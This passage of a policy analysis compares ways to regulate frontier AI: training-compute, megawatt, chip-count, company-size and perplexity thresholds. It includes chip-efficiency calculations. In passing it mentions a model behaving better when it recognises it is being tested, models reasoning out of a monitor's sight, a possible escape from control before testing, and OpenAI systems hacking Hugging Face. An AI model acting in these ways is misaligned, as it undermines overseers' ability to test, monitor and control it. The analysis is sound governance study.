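| Writing the attempts | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 | 0.4 × 10^24 | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| Training on the attempts | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 10.4 × 10^24 |

The total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's line, and pretraining accounts for 8.4 × 10^24 of it. In practice writing and training alternate, so the company crosses the line about three-quarters of the way through reinforcement learning. It has to consider the law before then, because the Act requires notice within two weeks of the company learning that it will cross.

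The Commission allows estimates to be off by up to 30%, and an estimate 30% too low would put this model at about 7.3 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold. A company that wanted to avoid the EU's duties could choose approximations that produce a low estimate. That choice wouldn't matter under California's SB 53, because training the model took only about a tenth of the operations needed for the law to apply.

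### When someone else modifies the model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a second company that trains the finished model further becomes the provider of a new model if its own training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For this model, a third is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on another 2.9 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, so very few customers would become providers. If the second company can't find out or estimate the original total, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

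The rule keeps a hospital or bank that adapts a model from taking on the developer's duties. Taken literally, it also lets several companies modify a model in turn without any of them becoming a provider. If three companies each added 30% to the computation used so far, the last version would have used 2.2 times the original amount.

California has tried two other rules. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, used a fixed amount. Fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered would have created a new covered model if it took more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. SB 53 instead depends on whether a developer has itself used, or plans to use, more than 10^26 operations. A company that added 5 × 10^24 FLOP to the model in the example would become a provider in the EU, but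 neither California rule would cover it.

### The ceilings in treaty proposals

Several authors want governments to agree to bar training runs above a FLOP line. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four specify thresholds: Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan and three proposals from 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last column of the table uses the earlier H100 assumptions of 1.4 kW per chip and 40% utilization.

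| Proposal | Prohibited above | Monitored or licensed above | Power to reach the ceiling in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (monitored) | 0.4 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | 4 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensed) | 400 MW |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensed) | 400 MW |

All four proposals aim to prevent catastrophe from very advanced AI, yet their ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand. Much of the gap comes from where each ceiling falls relative to existing models. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, used 38 times the computation that Scher and colleagues would allow. Their treaty would stop developers from repeating runs that were routine two years ago. Sacks places today's leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, so a ceiling there would stop training runs from growing without requiring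 developers to shrink them much.

The treaty's drafters are also choosing a margin of safety without good evidence of where the danger begins. Heim and Koessler stress how uncertain the risk is at any given amount of computation. Someone who fears that better algorithms will soon make 10^25 FLOP enough for a dangerous model has reason to set the ceiling well below that. But a ceiling that low would forbid many useful models and bring far more organizations under the treaty. About 290 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, while reaching 10^27 in the same time would take about 290,000.

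The two higher ceilings are stricter than they look because both proposals also limit computing speed. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit more than 10^19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre more than 10^20. If the lower limit applies to the training cluster, a year-long run at 40% utilization would reach only about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so that speed limit would stop most runs long before the FLOP ceiling did.

Three of the proposals are more alike at 10^25 FLOP than their ceilings suggest. Aguirre would require a license there, as would Miotti and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten classify Al Ramiah and colleagues' 10^25 line as a prohibition, which may be a little strong, although Koopmanschap helped write both papers. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, though their plan aims to halt training above some threshold.

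Supporters of a prohibition and supporters of a filter disagree mainly about whether there will be time to react. A filter works if developers can train a powerful model, test it and then add safeguards. If a model could escape control before anyone had tested it properly, or if the tests missed what made it dangerous, the safeguards would come too late. Someone who takes that possibility seriously can accept everything Heim and Koessler say about crude proxies and still prefer a prohibition.

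### Who has the figures

An inspector can't see a FLOP total from outside a building, whereas a large power connection is hard to hide. Supporters of FLOP lines reply that the people who need the total already have it. Developers choose the model's size and the amount of data, and they budget for the chip time. When they rent chips, the cloud company has its own records, which Ansari says already cover chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw for billing and other business purposes.

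This answers the worry that compliance would be impractical, but it doesn't show that the government would receive honest figures. A cloud company's records cover only its own machines, so they leave out any part of a training run done on the developer's own chips or with another supplier. Ansari finds that the EU, and the United States under its revoked order, both relied on developers' self-reported totals, with no independent technical check.

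Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recently showed how easily a company can report its training compute and how little outsiders know without that figure. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company disclosed in December that most of the models it released this year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. The totals include reinforcement learning and other later training. Days earlier, Sacks had put leading models at ten times that amount. Both could be right because, as one reply to the post points out, "most" leaves room for a few much larger models. The models at or below 10^26 FLOP are not frontier models under SB 53, so the duties that come with releasing a frontier model wouldn't apply to them, even though Anthropic says some of them advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

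## The case for other lines: installed chips, company size or measured capability

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, which gives drafters a reason to consider criteria other than electricity use and training compute. Other proposals would base regulation on the number of chips in a building, the size of a company, or a model's measured capabilities.

### Counting chips instead of megawatts

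A capacity line, like a megawatt line, applies to a facility, but it measures how fast the installed hardware can compute. Suppose two buildings each draw 20 MW, one to run 14,000 H100s and the other to store photographs. A megawatt line treats them the same, while a capacity line covers only the first. The Senate bill's clauses on rack power and liquid cooling are meant to draw the same distinction, but they rely on indirect signs of AI hardware.

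Executive Order 14110, now revoked, had a capacity line alongside its FLOP line. It required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if it met three conditions:

- The machines were in a single data center.
- Network links of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them.
- Their theoretical maximum speed was 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

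The networking condition exists because chips training one model together have to exchange results constantly, and slow links leave them idle. A building full of ordinary servers might have a high combined speed but be unable to work as one machine.

Because the test uses the theoretical maximum, the regulator doesn't have to estimate utilization. At the H100's 16-bit speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, a cluster needs 100,000 chips to meet the test, and those chips need about 140 MW. At 40% utilization, they would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for reporting a training run, so the two thresholds fit together well. But the order didn't specify a number format, and 50,000 chips would meet the test if it were applied to their 8-bit speed.

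Three of the treaty proposals with FLOP ceilings also include capacity lines, and all three start much lower than the order did. The table uses the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten collected, converted to H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

| Proposal | Licensed or monitored above | Prohibited above | Smallest facility covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s (monitored) | None given | Two servers in one rack |
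| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP/s, or 100 H100s (licensed) | 10^19 FLOP/s, or 10,000 H100s | A 12-meter shipping container |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1,000 H100s (licensed) | 10^20 FLOP/s, or 100,000 H100s | A small building with air-cooled chillers, like those on a hotel or supermarket |

Scher and colleagues set their line at sixteen H100s, about as much hardware as the Senate bill's 20-kilowatt rack could hold. The line is so low because their treaty has the lowest ceiling on training. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach that ceiling, so a single site below the line poses little threat.

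If the prohibitions apply to single facilities, they would affect the industry very differently. Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10,000 H100s is below the 16,384 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Aguirre's limit matches the executive order's test, and many of today's largest sites exceed it. The average site that Epoch AI tracks has about 206 MW of power, enough for 147,000 H100s.

The best argument for a capacity line, apart from its precision, is that governments can track chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. A registry could record each chip before it reached a data center. Even without a registry, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them.

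The main weakness is that regulators would struggle to find unregistered chips. A site with 10,000 H100s is fairly conspicuous because it needs large cooling equipment on a building of only about 2,000 square meters. One satellite-image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten describe found every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. A 1,000-chip site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital. A 100-chip container has no distinctive cooling, and millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much electricity.

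Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips could remain unaccounted for, enough to fill ten facilities at Aguirre's limit. They also think a determined owner might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The low limits in these treaties therefore depend on a good registry and on finding the chips that companies bought before the registry existed.

An owner can also replace old chips with faster ones without changing the building or its power supply, so inspectors would have to keep coming back. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge that setting FLOP thresholds poses no technical hurdle, but they think it would take significant effort to work out which data centers need monitoring based on their computing capacity.

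### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers as companies. The rules could take effect when a company's annual spending on AI research and development passes a threshold.

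Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for a spending threshold partly because of the weaknesses of training compute. Developers increasingly improve their models with reinforcement learning and by letting them compute for longer before answering, so the size of a training run reveals less about the resulting model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many of the risks come from how a company operates, including how well it protects its research and how it uses models internally, and a rule about one model is poorly suited to those risks. A spending threshold would also exempt small companies.

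Later events have strengthened this argument. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's recent disclosures, describes three models that the company has not released. The newest scores 186.3 on Anthropic's own index of general capability, compared with 179.4 for its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2. A company-based rule could cover how Anthropic uses and secures all of these models, regardless of whether it released them or how much computation each one took.

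Ball's case also gains support from a hack that California's SB 53 did not cover, in which OpenAI's systems broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes the gap to the law's reliance on a 10^26 threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A line based on company size would have covered OpenAI regardless of that threshold, though the law would still have needed a duty that applied to the incident.

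Defenders of compute thresholds can answer that a company's size is an even weaker indicator of danger than its training compute. A supermarket chain has enormous revenue and may train no AI models, while a new laboratory could have billions from investors and no revenue. Spending on AI research is a better measure than revenue, but accountants would have to decide what counts, and a company could split the work among partners to stay below the threshold. A government laboratory might not fit either test.

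A regulator also can't tell from a company's size which training run to worry about. Training compute can give advance warning of such a run, but *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) links this advantage to a period when progress came mainly from scale, so the advantage is weaker for models that rely more on reinforcement learning.

A law can combine a company-size line with a FLOP line, as SB 53 does. Its revenue condition would keep a lower FLOP line from burdening startups. McCandlish says Anthropic has recommended since June that the training threshold for large developers be lowered to 10^25 FLOP. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

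A line based on company size is a good way to decide who must publish a safety plan, protect whistleblowers or admit inspectors. It is much less useful for a moratorium, which has to name the activity it prohibits. If that activity is building a data center or training a model above some level, drafters need one of the other lines to set the level.

### Perplexity and the proposed limits

The most direct approach is to regulate models by capability. OpenAI has proposed doing this with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

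To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage it hasn't seen and records the probability the model assigns to each correct next token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Better models have lower scores. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the next three correct tokens. Its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

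On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested that developers agree on shared safety limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. According to 机器之心, he favors perplexity because one number summarizes a wide range of abilities and doesn't reach a maximum as ordinary tests do. It can also give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, before the riskier reinforcement learning begins.

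OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

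### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss "an excellent research tool" and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit.

Loss measures only pretraining, so it misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The table gives some of the figures that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's post. The losses come from tests on OpenAI's own code, and the capability scores come from Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks.

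| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. A loss limit would also barely distinguish between Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses even though their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

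It is harder to say how much a limit would slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* looked at open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers the models learn in training. It found that models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, which would still be a substantial delay.

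Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their scores look worse on purpose. They could change how a model learns at the end of pretraining, add other goals to its training, or test it on text in an unfamiliar format. These changes don't have to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. A company has more to lose by cheating on a test of finished models, because it has to either sell a worse product or lie about it.

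*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any token containing it. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones could be hard to distinguish from legitimate research choices.

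Companies' scores are hard to compare even if everyone is honest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores vary with the training data and with how a model divides text into tokens. We therefore can't tell which model is better from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 and Claude Fable 5.2's 0.237. Larsen and his co-authors think an independent body could create a shared test fairly easily.

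Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. He compares four recent Claude models that went through the same later training. Misbehavior in Anthropic's automated audits fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining. The evidence is thin, as Kaplan partly concedes, because there are only four models and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which may have improved its behavior.

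Pachocki's side also argues on safety grounds that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems that monitor them to improve as well.

Larsen and his co-authors agree with many of the criticisms but still support a perplexity limit. They expect companies to keep discovering better algorithms while the limit is in force, and those unused discoveries could leak or cause a sudden jump once the limit ended. They also think existing pretrained models may be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They would accept an incomplete standard now and amend it later, provided a reasonable third party enforced it.

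This seems right for a voluntary agreement, which companies can revise in weeks. A statute is harder to amend, and its drafters would have to specify a test, a scoring method and a threshold score that stayed meaningful as training methods changed. Barnett and colleagues rate capability thresholds as less technically ready than compute thresholds.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure finished models' general capability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models. A developer would wait some days after training a model before using it to help build more capable ones.

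### When a regulator can know

These options require different information, and some of it doesn't exist until a developer has built the model.

| Line | What the regulator needs to know | Earliest useful moment |
|---|---|---|
| Megawatts | Planned power supply | Before construction |
| Company size | Past revenue or research spending | Before construction, for an established company |
| Installed chips | Number, type and network connections | When the owner orders or installs the chips, before training |
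| Training FLOP | Planned model size, data and later training | Before training, as an estimate |
| Perplexity | Loss on an agreed set of text | During pretraining, before reinforcement learning |
| Tested capability | Results from the finished model | After training |

A developer can use scaling laws to forecast a model's loss before pretraining, so a perplexity limit could give somewhat earlier warning than the table suggests. But the regulator would be relying on the developer's forecast. Tests of a finished model are the most direct evidence of what it can do, but by the time they are available, someone could already have stolen the model or used it inside the company.

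## What more efficient chips do to a megawatt line

A regulator can apply a megawatt line before construction begins, but the amount of computing the line allows depends on which chips the data center uses. Each new generation of chips does more arithmetic with the same electricity, so a fixed line allows more computing over time.

### How fast the allowed computing grows

Suppose a law forbids new sites above 50 MW. Let C0 be the computing speed of the best legal site in the year the law takes effect, and let g be the factor by which chips improve each year in FLOP/s per watt. After t years, the best legal site has a speed of:

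C(t) = C0 × g^t

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the latest estimate of g, roughly 1.4, or a 40% improvement a year. At that rate, the computing possible under the line doubles in about two years and grows by a factor of 1.4^5, or 5.4, in five. To hold computing constant over those five years, a legislature would have to lower the line by the same factor, from 50 MW to about 9 MW.

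The 40% estimate is less reliable than it looks, because the same page gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies an improvement of only 29% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) had paired the 40% with a doubling every two years, and those two figures are consistent.

Figures in *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) suggest that the lower rate comes from slowing progress at 16-bit precision. A trillion 16-bit operations took 14.14 joules on Nvidia's P100 chip in 2016, 1.28 on the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 in 2024. The overall trend is a fall in energy per operation of 31% a year, which makes g about 1.45. But efficiency rose 11-fold in the first four years and only about threefold in the next four, when g was about 1.31. In the same study, when each chip is measured at the lowest precision it supports, energy per operation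 falls by 42% a year and g is about 1.72.

| Yearly gain, g | Doubling time | Computing under the line after five years | Line that holds computing at its 50 MW starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.29 | 2.7 years | 3.6 times | 14 MW |
| 1.40 | 2.1 years | 5.4 times | 9 MW |
| 1.45 | 1.9 years | 6.4 times | 8 MW |
| 1.72 | 1.3 years | 15 times | 3 MW |

At a g of 1.4, a 20 MW site can match the computing capacity of the original 50 MW site after 2.7 years. For AI, the difference between the 20 MW and 50 MW figures debated in New York therefore amounts to less than three years of chip progress.

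The formula describes a new site filled with the best chips on sale, but most sites use older ones. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. An existing site benefits from more efficient chips only when its owner replaces the old ones, which raises a separate question about what a new law should exempt.

### From the H100 to Vera Rubin

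Efficiency improves less smoothly in real products than in the formula. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, publishes an "all-in" power figure for each chip that includes its share of the server, network and cooling. Its *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives 1.37 kW for the H100, close to the 1.4 kW in the earlier examples. Its *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives 1.87 kW for a chip in the next generation, Blackwell, and SemiAnalysis puts the later GB300 version at 2.12 kW.

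Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, is now reaching customers. Nvidia publishes specifications for a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2,500 watts per chip. The chip's own rating depends on a software setting. Chu, Patel and Nishball (*Vera Rubin*, 2026) describe a setting of 1,800 watts for the best performance per watt and one of 2,300 watts for the highest speed.

| Chip | Power rating | Facility power per chip | 16-bit speed (10^15 FLOP/s) | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed |
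|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 1.37 kW | 0.99 | 1.98 | Not supported |
| GB200 | 1,200 W | 1.87 kW | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| GB300 | 1,400 W | 2.12 kW | 2.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Rubin | 1,800 or 2,300 W | 2.5 kW | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |

The next table converts these figures into training times, assuming 40% utilization. Its last column gives the facility power of a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP/s, the threshold in President Biden's revoked executive order.

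| Chip and precision | Days to 10^26 FLOP at 20 MW | Days to 10^26 FLOP at 50 MW | Power of a 10^20 FLOP/s cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 200 | 80 | 139 MW |
| GB200, 16-bit | 108 | 43 | 75 MW |
| GB300, 16-bit | 123 | 49 | 85 MW |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 90 | 36 | 63 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 100 | 40 | 69 MW |
| GB200, 8-bit | 54 | 22 | 37 MW |
| GB300, 8-bit | 61 | 25 | 42 MW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 21 | 8 | 14 MW |

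Between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026, 8-bit computing per megawatt rose by a factor of 4.8, or about 48% a year. At 16 bits it rose by a factor of only 2.2, or 22% a year. The 8-bit figure matters more for frontier models because, as far as Epoch AI knows, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers. At 8 bits, 20 MW of Rubin chips can train a model in about half the time 50 MW of H100s would take.

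The two rates differ because Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's arithmetic units for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers but not for 16-bit ones. Chu and colleagues read this as a bet that most training and inference will move to the smaller formats. Based on the chip's own power rating, Rubin does at most 7% more 16-bit arithmetic per watt than the GB200.

Chip efficiency also improves in jumps. The H200, which followed the H100, has more memory, but SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists the same speed and power, so it allowed no more arithmetic per megawatt. The GB300 does about 12% less arithmetic per megawatt than the GB200 at 8 and 16 bits, since its extra power goes mainly toward faster 4-bit arithmetic. Rubin then nearly tripled 8-bit arithmetic per megawatt.

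Part of that last jump comes from MaxLPS, the power-management software that Nvidia's 100 MW design relies on. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* reports Nvidia's figure of up to 40% more chips within the same power budget. Without those extra chips, each Rubin chip would need 3.5 kW, and a 50 MW site would take 12 days instead of 8 at 8-bit precision. The gain since the H100 would then be about 36% a year. The 8-bit rate is therefore above Epoch AI's 40% a year with the extra chips and below it without them, so 1.4 seems a fair working value for now.

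This pace of improvement may not last. Training at 4 bits would double Rubin's speed again, so the 50 MW site would need only about four days. Epoch AI sees little or no room to lower precision after that, and thinks the industry had captured most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025. Later improvements would have to come from better circuits and designs.

### Delivered computing

All these figures depend on peak speeds. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that peak operations per watt don't predict how much energy a real system uses to serve a model, because moving data takes more energy than the arithmetic. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) shows a steady rise in efficiency over five generations of Google's chips, but it bases this on peak speed and rated power, even though it cites a recommendation to use average power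 and useful output instead.

Reflection AI's training run on GB300s shows how far a developer can fall short of the efficiency improvement on the data sheet. At the useful speed those chips achieved and 2.12 kW per chip, a 50 MW site would need 169 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, twice as long as with older H100s at 40% utilization. One run can't establish a trend, and the cause may have been the model's design or immature software.

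Inference has been improving faster than the FLOP figures suggest. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) puts Rubin's memory bandwidth at 2.8 times that of the GB300. In its comparison of the two systems running the same model, Rubin produced about twice as much text per megawatt when each user received up to 100 tokens a second, and about four times as much at 200.

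Software also affects how much work a data center can do per megawatt. Against a GB200 running 2025 software, Rubin's lead was about sixfold at 200 tokens a second, so some of the larger multiples in Nvidia's charts come from comparing new software with old. An operator can install better software without buying chips or drawing more power. For sponsors who worry about job losses or surveillance, a fixed megawatt line may therefore weaken faster than the 40% figure implies.

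A megawatt line could speed up gains in chip efficiency. Google's engineers say that performance per watt now matters more than performance per dollar of ownership cost, because it is hard to get enough power for new sites. Chu and colleagues add that several large cloud companies and AI developers already run their chips below full power to get more work from a limited power supply. A company facing a legal limit would have even more reason to do this.

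### What the line still does

Supporters can reply that more efficient chips don't weaken the line at all for its original purpose of limiting a data center's local effects. A 50 MW site uses 50 MW of generating and grid capacity whether it holds H100s or Rubins, and the noise of its cooling equipment doesn't depend on how many FLOP the chips perform. Better chips therefore give someone who wants to protect a local grid no reason to lower the line to 9 MW.

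This is right, though the burden of 50 MW depends on the place. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites a market monitor's finding that data centers contributed up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states over the year to early 2026. Some observers blame the grid operator's forecasts instead. Between 2020 and 2025, states with many data centers often had smaller price increases than the national average. A legislature might reasonably revise a grid limit when spare capacity changes, but chip efficiency has little bearing on that decision.

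The reply works well for Hochul's order, but it addresses only part of the purpose of the U.S. Senate bill, which is also meant to protect "the future of humanity". As chips become more efficient, the same 20 MW limit can keep protecting the grid while restricting AI less.

A better defense of the line as a restraint on AI is that it could slow training considerably even if it never moved, unless developers compensated with longer runs or many linked sites. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it grows 125-fold in three years, while efficiency gains of 40% a year would make a 50 MW site only 2.7 times faster.

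But slowing the growth of the largest runs doesn't prevent runs as large as today's. Ostrovsky puts recent frontier training at around 10^26 FLOP, which a 50 MW site full of Rubin chips could complete in little more than a week. Better algorithms also produce more capability from each FLOP. A fixed megawatt line therefore reassures only those who think the danger begins somewhat above today's frontier.

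### Denser racks and the 20-kilowatt test

The Senate bill's other number is 20 kilowatts per rack, and power per rack is rising even as chips become more efficient. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, called a 40 kW rack "ultra-high density" in 2022. By 2025, dozens of new facilities had to handle racks above 100 kW. The 72 chips in a Vera Rubin rack draw at least 130 kW at the lower power setting, not counting the rack's other equipment.

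This closes the loophole of putting only one server in each rack, which works with H100s. Eight Rubin chips at 1,800 watts each draw 14.4 kW. If the rest of the server adds 53%, as Epoch AI calculates for the GB200, a single server needs about 22 kW, enough to fail the test.

Racks for ordinary computing are also drawing more power, so the rack test will probably apply to more buildings that have nothing to do with AI. A 20 kW rack was a fairly good sign of specialized equipment in 2022, but it will be a weaker one if racks for databases and web services reach that level.

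A small site with dense racks doesn't meet the bill's equipment test, because the building must also exceed 20 MW. About 5,700 Rubin chips can reach 10^20 FLOP/s at 8 bits in about 80 racks, each far above 20 kW, but with MaxLPS the cluster needs only 14 MW. The owner could build it unless the bill's "at scale" clause applied.

### Three ways to repair the line

A legislature could write a falling limit into the law. If the law assumed that chip efficiency improves 40% a year, the limit would drop by 29% a year, from 50 MW to 36, 26, 18, 13 and 9 MW over five years. Companies would know the limits in advance, and nobody would have to recalculate them.

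The schedule depends on an accurate forecast of chip efficiency. If efficiency actually rose by 29% a year, the computing allowed under the line would shrink by a third over five years; if it rose by 72% a year, the allowance would nearly triple. Even if the forecast were right on average, efficiency jumps between chip generations, so the line would become too strict between releases and too loose when a new generation such as Rubin arrived.

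The law would also need to specify which year's limit applies to a building. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and the limit would fall by half in that time. A developer could start a legal 40 MW project and open it under a 26 MW limit. Applying the limit in force when construction starts would avoid this, but developers would rush to start early.

At 9 MW the law would cover many more ordinary buildings, including sites too small for satellite searches to find reliably.

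Indexing would adjust the megawatt line using measured efficiency instead of a forecast. Each year an agency would publish the computing speed per watt of the best available system. The new line would be the original line multiplied by the original efficiency and divided by the new efficiency. A statute would have to spell out this calculation. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act has no formula for automatically adjusting its FLOP threshold.

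The adjusted line depends on how the agency defines efficiency. If it adjusts a 50 MW line based on the H100 for Rubin, the new line is 23 MW using 16-bit speeds, 10 MW using 8-bit speeds, and 5 MW using the lowest precision each chip supports. The agency would also have to count overhead the same way for both chips. At 16 bits, the efficiency gain from the H100 to the GB200 is 85% with SemiAnalysis' figures and about 73% with Epoch AI's overhead factors. An agency that took the H100's power from SemiAnalysis and the GB200's from Epoch AI would find a gain of only 18%.

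Manufacturers' advertised speeds would be a poor basis for an index. Nvidia used to double its figures by assuming a pattern of zeros in the data that programmers rarely used, and Chu and colleagues think its top figure for Rubin may also be "purely marketing". Independent tests that measure both speed and power, such as those in the MLPerf benchmark, would be a sounder basis. Even then, a falling index would tighten the limit on buildings whose effect on the grid hadn't changed.

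The third repair keeps the megawatt line and adds a test of computing speed. The law would cover a site if it exceeded 50 MW or if its installed chips together exceeded a set speed. The power test would protect the grid, and the speed test would still track computing capacity as chips became more efficient. In the table above, the power needed to run a 10^20 FLOP/s cluster at 16-bit precision falls from 139 MW to 63 MW, while its computing speed stays the same.

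Copying the executive order's threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s would add little at first. A 50 MW site full of Rubin chips reaches only 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so it would still meet the megawatt condition before the computing one. A threshold of about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16 bits, equal to 36,500 H100s or 9,000 Rubins, would preserve what 50 MW allowed with H100s. If the drafter cares mainly about frontier training, 8-bit speed is the better measure, and the equivalent threshold is 7.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 4,100 Rubins.

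This repair is the most convincing because it doesn't use one number for two purposes. Its drawback is that inspectors have to count chips, which they can't do from a utility bill. Ansari considers metered power a workable rough guide to computing activity, but it can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and no published study reports its false-alarm rate. Regulators could use power readings to choose which sites to inspect, then apply the legal test to what they find inside.

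Power readings will become a worse guide to computing speed as the mix of chips widens. Epoch AI uses satellite images of cooling systems to estimate the power available for computing equipment, and thinks its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. That error is about as large as one year of efficiency gains. An outsider who doesn't know whether a building holds H100s or Rubins could be wrong about its 8-bit speed by a factor of almost five.

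### Measuring the rate of decay

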